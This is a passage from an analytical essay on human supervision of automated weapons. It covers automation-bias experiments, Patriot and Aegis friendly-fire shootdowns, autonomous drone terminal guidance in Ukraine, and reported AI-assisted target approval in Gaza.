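Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed a much larger and more varied group of about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received the opinion of a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

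Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice, including rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Holbrook's figures are far higher, partly because they exclude trials in which the adviser agreed. With those trials included, Holbrook's participants changed their answers in about 30% of trials in the first experiment and 35% in the second.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how people's background in AI affects their behaviour. They measured background with one index that combined familiarity, experience and knowledge. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand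 it.

The drop at the upper end is less certain than the rise, because few respondents scored that high. The average score on the index was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on both knowledge questions. Many more people have used AI systems since the survey appeared in 2023, so army recruits drawn from the public today might fall at quite different points on the curve.

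The 20%, 25% and 16% figures measure how willing people were to follow the algorithm, not how often they were wrong to do so. They include people who used the advice well by switching from a wrong answer to a right one. The advice was right half the time, so a change of answer isn't necessarily automation bias.

Respondents also switched more often when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" than when told that testing was still going on, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. They followed human analysts more than algorithms when the adviser was described as well tested, but followed algorithms more when it was described as still being tested. Respondents with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to what they were told about an algorithm's testing.

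Horowitz and Kahn's argument for using ordinary adults in this experiment is doubtful. They see no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently, but in the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. A trained aircraft spotter has much more reason to trust her own answer than someone who can barely do the task.

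The survey results suggest that this difference matters. Respondents who got all the practice rounds right changed their answers about 18% of the time after an algorithm's advice, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. Respondents also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after an algorithm's advice in the harder rounds, which gave them less time, hid more of the aircraft and always came last. The increase therefore cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

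### Overriding a machine that was right

People who resist a machine's advice are not always good supervisors. Horowitz and Kahn use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to an algorithm's when the evidence favours the algorithm. They find signs of it among people with the least background in AI. An armed force that chose its operators for their scepticism might therefore select people who reject good advice along with bad.

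The same rate of deference can be too high or too low, depending on how accurate the machine is. Suppose that the robot in Holbrook's first experiment had been right 95% of the time, that its errors had been unrelated to the participants' errors, and that participants had still deferred to it in 58% of disagreements. They would have switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 2% of trials, and kept a wrong answer when the robot was right in about 11%. Their final answers would have been right about 85% of the time, which is better than the 72% they achieved alone but worse than the robot's 95%.

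An experiment with worthless advice shows that people don't reliably detect such advice when they get no feedback, but it cannot show that they defer to machines too much in general. As identification software improves, supervisors who insist on their own judgement will cause a larger share of the mistakes, unless they have information that the software lacks.

When an operator supervises an autonomous weapon, mistaken vetoes and mistaken attacks are not equally bad. A mistaken veto spares a fighter who may go on to kill someone, while a mistaken attack kills a civilian. It can be right to accept several mistaken vetoes to prevent one mistaken attack, even if this makes the weapon and its operator less accurate together than the weapon would be alone. How many it is right to accept depends on what the fighter could do next, which the percentage of correct decisions doesn't measure.

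Like Douer and Meyer's model, these experiments do not allow for mercy, since a participant who recognised an enemy and spared him would count as making a mistake.

### Training, explanation and accountability

Training seems to help, but different kinds of training address different failures. The operators in the four-drone simulation trained until they could run the drones competently, yet they still let the drones destroy eight targets that should have been spared, mostly when the operators were busy. A lighter workload would probably have prevented more of these mistakes than teaching them more about the system. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws a related lesson from aviation, where the design of a system's interface contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

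Learning about AI may do more to reduce misplaced deference. Horowitz and Kahn looked separately at switches from a wrong answer to a right one or from a right answer to a wrong one. Among respondents who had done badly when practising, about half of these switches were improvements for those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Guessing when to follow advice that is right half the time would also make about half of the switches improvements. The respondents with more background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, which would reduce both misplaced deference and misplaced resistance.

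But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed, and did not train anyone. People with more background in AI might also be more careful or more used to puzzles on a screen, and a course on machine learning would not necessarily give an operator these qualities. The results for practice scores have the same weakness, though someone who knows she is good at identifying aircraft would plausibly be more willing to disagree with a machine.

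A general warning seems to do little. Holbrook's robot warned participants that it could be wrong, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed with them. Telling operators when the machine is likely to fail, such as at dusk or with people carrying tools, would be more useful. They could then check those cases more carefully and leave the easy ones to the machine.

The evidence on explanations is weaker because Holbrook's robot gave its opinion without reasons. His experiments therefore do not show whether good reasons would have helped people reject bad advice. They do show that a machine's manner can influence people even when its advice is no better. In the second experiment, participants changed their identifications in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its answer, and in 67.9% and 68.9% with two machines that talked to them. The effect is small, but making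 a weapon's software more conversational to keep operators engaged might also make them slightly more deferential.

Additional information can also distract people. One version of the four-drone simulation warned operators about upcoming busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. Under heavy workload, its users did significantly worse than everyone else. They trusted warnings about the distant future as much as warnings about the next five minutes, and spent their time rearranging the schedule instead of dealing with the present. An explanation of why a weapon has selected a target could similarly distract an operator who has to read it during the veto window.

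Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals. But in Holbrook's experiment, participants had already given an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. Answering first may help only if people have good evidence for their answer. It is also hard to arrange with a supervised weapon, because the operator usually looks at a person only after the weapon has marked him.

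Accountability could make operators check the machine more carefully, or it could make them follow it because that is easier to defend afterwards. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) discusses automation and accountability as connected ethical problems in the design of military software, but she does not report a trial. Holbrook's robot reminded participants that the decisions were theirs, and they said they took the task seriously. They still deferred to the robot, but they also knew that nobody would question them about a strike. A fair test would require some operators to explain their decisions to a superior who knew whether the machine had been right, and compare them with operators who did not have to.

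Such a test should also cover cases where holding operators to account makes them perform worse. If an officer has to justify every veto but never has to justify letting an attack go ahead, accountability gives her a reason not to intervene. An armed force that wanted its operators to use their judgement would have to ask them to justify both vetoing attacks and allowing them.

### What people say about machines and what they do

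People who work with military AI often say they would not let it make moral decisions for them. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study, participants received advice on ethical military decisions from either a robot or a human. Both groups struggled with the conflict between saving the most lives and keeping to moral principles. Those with the robot often questioned its right to advise them. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought it was useful for intelligence but not for advice. No one in this group said they had followed the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

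These comments are self-reports, and few people would admit to following a machine blindly. Holbrook's participants might have given equally independent-sounding reasons for changing their answers. The comments are still useful because they show that people faced with a moral dilemma looked for their own reasons and did not regard the robot as an authority.

General opinions about AI are a poor guide to how someone will supervise it. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that AI is dangerous and 36% found it sinister, but 46% thought it was on balance more accurate than humans. These opinions are consistent, since someone may fear what armies will do with AI and still believe it when it identifies an aircraft. Respondents who trusted AI more tended to follow it more, so attitudes help predict who will defer, but not whether that person will catch a particular mistake.

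Surveys that ask officers or the public how acceptable a weapon is with more or less human oversight have a similar limitation. They can show that people want a human to be able to intervene, which a government might reasonably take into account, but people's approval would not make a supervisor more likely to notice that the man on the road is carrying a shovel. Respondents have to imagine the supervisor, and may picture someone attentive who sees the target clearly and has time to think.

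The distrust in the field study and the deference in Holbrook's experiments are compatible because they concern different questions. People seem reluctant to rely on a machine to judge whether killing someone is right, but much more willing to rely on it to identify that person. A supervised weapon mostly provides identifications, such as classifying a man as a fighter. An operator who would never take moral advice from a computer may still accept that classification and see no reason to stop the attack.

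## Accidents in air defence systems that a human could stop

Air defence crews have supervised automatic weapons for decades, sometimes under missile attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, lists Phalanx, Aegis and the US Army's Patriot among the weapons that have long been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions. Their crews are trained soldiers and sailors, unlike most participants in experiments, and official inquiries into their worst mistakes explain in some detail why nobody stopped the weapon.

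### How Patriot and Aegis change modes

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's approval to fire, and in automatic mode an operator can veto the shot. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorised Safeguard to start, the computer mostly controlled the battle. That suited a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, in a more crowded sky where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing,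 and gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement under way. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews first used it in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles.

Aegis gives its users finer control. A ship's commander chooses rules in advance, called doctrines, and can apply different ones to different threats. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022) describes commanders mixing four levels of autonomy according to where the ship is and what might attack it. For example, a captain might allow automatic fire at anything that comes in low and fast from a hostile coast without answering an identification signal, but require approval for anything high enough to be an airliner. Davidovic thinks such rules let the ship carry out the commander's intentions without the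 commander making every decision. However, they do this only in situations the commander foresaw, and a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder would also fit the rule for automatic fire.

When a weapon fires at the wrong aircraft, inquiries do not always make clear which mode the weapon was in, so readers may not know whether its operator approved the shot or failed to veto it.

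### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

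The crew had few ways to discover that the symbol was wrong. Patriot classified missiles partly by how they flew, and its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used into this Patriot battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of what was in the air. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone.

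The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting was hard to justify because the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. A minute was enough time to send a command, but the crew lacked the information that would have given them a reason to send it.

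It is unclear whether the Patriot crew failed to veto an automatic launch against the Tornado or launched the missile themselves. Hawley blames the 2003 shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and his account implies that Patriot units were using it at the time. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile but does not say which mode the system was in. If the crew launched it themselves, a human approved the attack, and a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented it.

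US Central Command also investigated and found no negligence by the crew. Nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). American officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF failure. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the Army used it, and the minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

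### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before it fired at anything. Batteries kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. The system again needed something like human approval to fire, instead of firing unless someone vetoed it. The key had the same effect in the Aegis demonstration that Scharre watched.

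Just after midnight on 2 April, Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile heading for a battery near Karbala. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, had left the battery by then, so his account in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) relies on unnamed sources. They told him that the symbol looked more credible than earlier false alarms, that several batteries appeared to be tracking the missile, and that it was predicted to hit the battery itself. With seconds left, an officer at the battalion's control centre ordered the battery to bring its launchers to readiness. Because the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, it fired.

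The ballistic missile track was false. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference had produced it, and that the interceptor, which uses its own seeker to search for a target as it gets close, found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley thinks the officer only wanted to get ready to fire, and either didn't know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. If so, the person best placed to veto the attack approved it without realising it. Requiring human approval does not protect anyone if the person giving it doesn't know they are approving an attack.

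Riggs reports that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the interceptors launched before anyone checked. Checking the speed might have saved White if the system was tracking his aircraft but had mislabelled it. If Hawley is right that the track was false and the F/A-18 just happened to be nearby, the speed on the screen might have looked like a missile's.

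The accounts also disagree about the crews' conduct. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch, saying there was enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but gave no details. Both could be right if the crews' training differed from the written procedures. The reprimand partly resembles Elish's moral crumple zones, though this officer's order did set off the launch.

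The standby arrangement is a partial exception to the claim in ARI's paper that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Commanders changed those conditions within days of losing the Tornado, but they had to improvise around an automatic mode with no intermediate setting, and their solution depended on everyone remembering what the word "ready" would do.

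### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, examined Patriot's performance in the invasion. In its published summary, the board identified three weaknesses behind the accidents. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software.

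The Board thought such a protocol would be needed in a heavy missile attack, but it suited this war badly. In 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. This imbalance matters even if the system recognised all nine missiles and each friendly flight had the same small chance of appearing on a screen as a missile.

| Chance that a friendly flight looks like a missile | Expected number of false missiles | Share of apparent missiles that are false |
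|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

Even if the system classified 999 out of every 1,000 friendly flights correctly, about four in five of its apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, only 4% of the apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft. How much a crew should trust a missile symbol therefore depends on both the software's accuracy and what else is in the sky. The real share of false missiles may have been high. Riggs says there were hundreds of false tracks, many of which did not correspond to any aircraft, though more than one battery may have counted the same track.

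The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley led the Army's own work on the problem after Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had not accepted that supervising an automatic weapon is a different job from operating one by hand. After 1991 the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training, although people who supervise complicated automation usually need more training. The training they did receive favoured rote drills.

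Hawley thinks that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Heyns reached a similar conclusion about operators who lack time or information, but lack of skill can have the same effect even when operators have enough of both. Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are very bad at staying alert for rare failures and at keeping track of a situation they are not controlling. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

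Hawley's pessimism deserves some weight because it predates the accidents. In 1992 he drafted a paper warning the Army about these problems, and a specialist on the team that investigated the shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley adds that his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than their number or timing. His warning shows that over-trust was a foreseeable danger, but not how often supervision fails.

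The Army's training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

Davidovic's account of weapons testing suggests that new displays could also weaken the operator's control. When operators in a test wrongly distrust a system, developers change the display until the operators agree with the system more often. This may make the operators and the weapon more accurate together, but it also makes it easier for operators to accept whatever the system proposes. Where a crew's hesitation is the last protection for a friendly pilot, a display that removes it creates a danger that an ordinary test might not reveal.

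### When people kept the decision

Leaving the decision to people would not prevent every such accident, because people made the decision in the worst one. On 3 July 1988 Captain Will Rogers of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes ordered the attack on Iran Air Flight 655, which his crew had mistaken for an F-14. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but sailors in the combat information centre reported that it was descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and fixation on the task may have led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

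The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to compare successive readings on a small one to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. But Rogers had several minutes to decide, far longer than the Patriot crews had, and the ship would not have fired unless he acted.

The case is awkward for the argument from dignity. Rogers believed that he was attacking the crew of a fighter that was about to attack his ship, and he decided that this was justified. He considered the lives of a fighter crew who were not there, but nobody considered the lives of the 290 people on the airliner. Human approval does not guarantee that anyone considers the people who will die, especially when they appear only as a mark on a screen.

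Software with sensible rules would probably have spared the airliner, as Scharre argues, because the Aegis data were right. That is not enough to conclude that Aegis should have made the decision, because in the Tornado's case the Patriot software was wrong and the crew believed it. A person can correct a machine only by having information the machine lacks or by noticing something it has left out. The Patriot crew had almost no information apart from what the system gave them, and the Vincennes crew added a false belief of their own.

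In December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, bad data and a bad decision led the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg to fire at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to their carrier. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators held the captain responsible and concluded that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him.

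The crew of the Gettysburg had poor information. The network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had been failing for weeks. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was also faulty, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

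Other people could have overridden the captain, much as an operator overrides a machine. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." People aboard the Gettysburg did not hear or did not heed calls to cease fire, and the group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes, the Navy's term for subordinates failing to challenge a mistake firmly enough. Intervening in time can therefore be difficult even when a person decides to fire, although others at least have a chance to hear the decision and object.

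### Shots that crews withheld

Riggs describes three occasions in 2003 when Patriot crews nearly fired at the wrong target but held back. He witnessed only the first. Before the invasion, in a command post in Kuwait, soldiers were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A contractor who knew something the operators didn't had stopped the attack. The Register (2004) carries a witness's account of the same scene, but the witness was probably from Riggs's television crew, so it does little to confirm the story.

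In the second case, on the night White died, officers at another battery about 100 miles to the south saw the classification of the other F/A-18 in his flight change from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they waited to look more closely at the flight data and did not fire. Riggs's sources say that being further to the rear gave them more time. If this is accurate, the officers avoided the mistake that killed White, when a crew with the same kind of system fired at a false missile before anyone checked it. This suggests that a supervisor with time and useful data can catch such a mistake.

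The next day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. Their inaction spared the pilots, but it involved less judgement than the second case. If one of the 15 had been a real missile, the same distrust could have let it through.

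It is not clear in any of these cases that an operator stopped a weapon that would otherwise have fired by itself. If the launchers were still on standby, the crews spared the aircraft by withholding approval, not by using a veto. According to the inquiry into the Gettysburg, the ship targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. Seck gives no reason, so the crew may have decided not to fire or may not have got round to it.

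### What automatic fire protected

The same Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused injuries or damage. According to Riggs, Army commanders credited the first interception over Kuwait with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. A soldier in a control station later told Riggs that he had at first wondered whether that missile was real. After a few more weeks of false alarms, a soldier with the same doubt might have hesitated too long.

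It is unclear how much the automatic mode contributed to the interceptions. The Board calls the protocol largely automatic but does not estimate how many missiles crews would have missed in semi-automatic mode. The missiles were also relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. Hawley has no doubt that intercepting ballistic missiles requires more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides, because the process is too complex and fast for a person to take part in every step. He also supports automatic fire against saturation attacks, which could overwhelm a crew that trusted the system too little.

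After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, so every shot needed its specific approval. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone could grant approval. There were no more ballistic missiles to intercept, so his view was never tested. The shootdowns stopped after the restriction, but there were no further Patriot launches at all, so it is unclear whether the approval requirement prevented any accidents.

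Requiring human approval only for targets that might have a crew would not have saved either aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003, because the system had classified both as missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose roughly this rule, with automatic fire allowed against missiles. The rule is only as safe as the machine's ability to recognise uncrewed targets, which a human override is supposed to check.

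### Why no failure rate follows

Accident reports tempt readers to conclude that overrides usually fail. The figure they would need is

failure rate = wrong attacks nobody stopped ÷ (wrong attacks nobody stopped + wrong attacks somebody stopped)

Inquiries record some of the failures but almost none of the successes. If both aircraft lost in 2003 count as failures and all three of Riggs's cases count as successes, the failure rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. If crews also rejected 95 false missile tracks that nobody reported, the rate is 2 out of 100. Many unreported successes are plausible because there were hundreds of false tracks, but many of those tracks may have vanished by themselves or appeared where no launcher could have engaged them. Even the two failures are open to question, since the crew that shot down the Tornado may have approved the attack.

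Hawley notes that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. This figure doesn't measure how often supervisors failed to stop a wrong shot. It would be the same if the system had proposed two wrong attacks and crews had stopped neither, or if it had proposed 100 and crews had stopped 98.

The record contains equally little evidence of how often supervisors stop an attack that should have gone ahead. Crews engaged all nine threatening missiles, so they seem to have made no mistake of this kind. But nine successes are compatible with a fairly high rate of mistaken vetoes. If crews had a 28% chance of wrongly stopping each shot, independently of the others, they would still have let all nine go ahead about 5% of the time.

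Successful vetoes are missing from the record mainly because they leave no wreckage or bereaved family. Even after White's death, the military took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A pilot whom a crew nearly shot down may never find out. Riggs saw an officer write daily reports about the false missiles and heard that the reports went to higher command. According to an internal Army document, a battery in Jordan had met the problem before the invasion, but the information did not reach units in Kuwait. None of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working on the night White died, so even that attack is nearly impossible to reconstruct accurately.

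The inquiries also overrepresent some victims. Most of these accidents involved American or British aircrew, whose governments wanted to know what had happened. The downing of Flight 655 led to an inquiry after an international outcry, but a mistaken attack on a few unknown people in enemy territory might not.

To calculate a failure rate, an armed force would have to log every false track, what the operator did about it, and what the object turned out to be. The last of these would often be unknown, because when a crew holds fire and nothing hits them, the symbol disappears from the screen and they may never learn whether it was a piloted aircraft or a radar fault.

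## Human checks on drones and AI targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Jamming in Ukraine may cut the radio link to a drone seconds before it hits its target, so the operator cannot count on the drone receiving an order to stop in the way that the crew of a Patriot battery or a cruiser usually can with their weapon. In Gaza and Iran the difficulty came earlier, when Israeli and American staff had to approve targets that software had helped to prepare. The number of targets and the pressure to work quickly may have left them little time to judge each one.

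### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

The operator of a small attack drone usually watches video from its camera and steers it into the target by radio. If the enemy jams the signal, the operator can no longer see or steer. Engineers have responded with terminal guidance, software on the drone that keeps it heading for a chosen target during the last part of the flight. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes full autonomy as rare. Most systems use autonomy for terminal guidance, navigating through jamming or avoiding collisions, not for choosing targets.

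One example is the Bumblebee, a drone that companies led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, have supplied to Ukraine. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a person selects the target and the drone can then complete the attack alone, including the final strike. An attack with terminal guidance would run roughly like this:

1. The operator flies the drone towards the enemy and searches the video for a target.
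2. She picks out a truck and tells the drone to attack it, which counts as approval.
3. The software follows the truck in the camera image and steers towards it. If the drone accepts an abort command and the link still works, she can call the attack off.
4. Jamming cuts the link, or the drone gets too close to turn away. Her power to abort ends at whichever moment comes first.
5. The drone hits the truck, or whatever its software now takes to be the truck.

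Transformer does not say how late a Bumblebee's operator can call it back. In a hypothetical case, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. If the operator selects a truck from a kilometre away and jamming cuts her link when the drone is halfway there, she has 18 seconds to change her mind. Nobody can call the drone back during the remaining 18 seconds, and because she has also lost the video, she may never learn that a bus pulled up beside the truck.

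A drone like this is not strictly an autonomous weapon system, because a person selects the target. It also does better on the argument from dignity than a supervised gun whose operator has only a veto, because somebody looked at the truck and decided to destroy it and kill the people in it. The operator does lose the chance to call off the attack if the facts change, which the duty of precautions may require. An artillery crew loses the same chance as soon as it fires. But a shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, whereas tracking software might lose the truck behind some trees and lock on to another one, whose occupants nobody chose to attack.

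Developers have reason to worry about what targeting software can recognise. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that every Ukrainian drone company interviewed said it always leaves the final strike to people. The companies may mean only that a person chooses the target, as with the Bumblebee. If they mean a person controls the drone until it hits, their drones cannot finish an attack when jamming cuts the link. The companies have a commercial interest in sounding careful, and an outsider can't easily check what a drone does after its link fails.

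A designer could make the drone break off whenever it loses contact, but the enemy could then stop every attack with a jammer. Ukraine's losses also push it towards more autonomy. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, wants operators off the battlefield. He aims first to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually to reach full autonomy. Operators far from the front would be safer, but they would depend even more on communications.

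Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is more autonomous than the Bumblebee because it destroys Russian drones in the air without anyone approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. This is persuasive because, as with the exception for Phalanx, nobody is on board the target.

### When approval becomes a brief chance to object

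Decision-support software can weaken a human check even though it only proposes or ranks targets and people formally make the decision. Requiring human approval is in principle a stronger safeguard than a veto, because no attack happens without it. But if a reviewer has a few seconds for each target and her superiors expect her to pass nearly all of them, she has little more than a short veto, because a target goes through unless she finds an objection in that time.

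Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, according to The Cipher Brief. People validate the targets before any attack, and Ukrainian officials emphasise that the software filters information for human judgement without replacing that judgement. The Cipher Brief asks at what point this validation stops being a real check.

The answer depends on the number of reviewers and the length of each check as well as the volume. At 30 seconds each, 12,000 checks take 100 hours, which three people could manage in a working week. At ten minutes each, they take 2,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 50 people. The Cipher Brief gives neither the number of reviewers nor the length of a check, so it offers no direct evidence of rubber-stamping in Ukraine, though the fear is reasonable.

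### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

After Hamas massacred civilians in Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military reportedly used three programs, called the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, to list potential bombing targets in Gaza, which specialists in its targeting division then approved or rejected. This account comes from investigations that the magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024, based on anonymous Israeli sources. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) bases part of its argument on these investigations.

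Sources in the division told the magazines that automation had raised its output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One compared the work to a factory, complained that there was no time to look deeply into a target, and thought that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another said that people often rubber-stamped Lavender's choices, and normally spent about 20 seconds checking that each target was a man before authorising a bombing. The systems reportedly erred in about 10% of cases, and sometimes marked people who had only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

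If this is accurate, the check could hardly catch the errors that mattered most. It might save a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but a man with no connection to any militant group would still be approved as a target. Another minute of review would not help him if the reviewer used it only to confirm that he was male.

The volume of targets does not seem to have been the only reason for haste. A hundred checks of 20 seconds each take about 33 minutes, though this is a rough guide because the two numbers come from different investigations and may describe different lists. A division that produced 100 targets a day could probably have spent far longer on each if its commanders had wanted that. Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced scarcity of time, because pressure from superiors creates it, and contrast it with the inherent scarcity that leaders face when nuclear missiles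 may be on their way.

The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024. It denied using AI to identify terrorists, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The military made its statement on the record, while the magazines' sources are anonymous, and readers cannot tell how typical their experience was. Both accounts could be partly right, because analysts may not always have followed the rules. Logs of how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected would help settle the matter.

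Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice breached the duty of precautions. That seems right if the sources are accurate and their experience was common. They also claim that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of engaging impermissible targets, in breach of the rules on distinction and proportionality. This is less convincing as it stands, because even a careful method of choosing thousands of targets will almost certainly produce some mistakes. The more serious charge is that commanders knew about a particular kind of error and used a check that could not detect it.

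### More than 1,000 targets in a day

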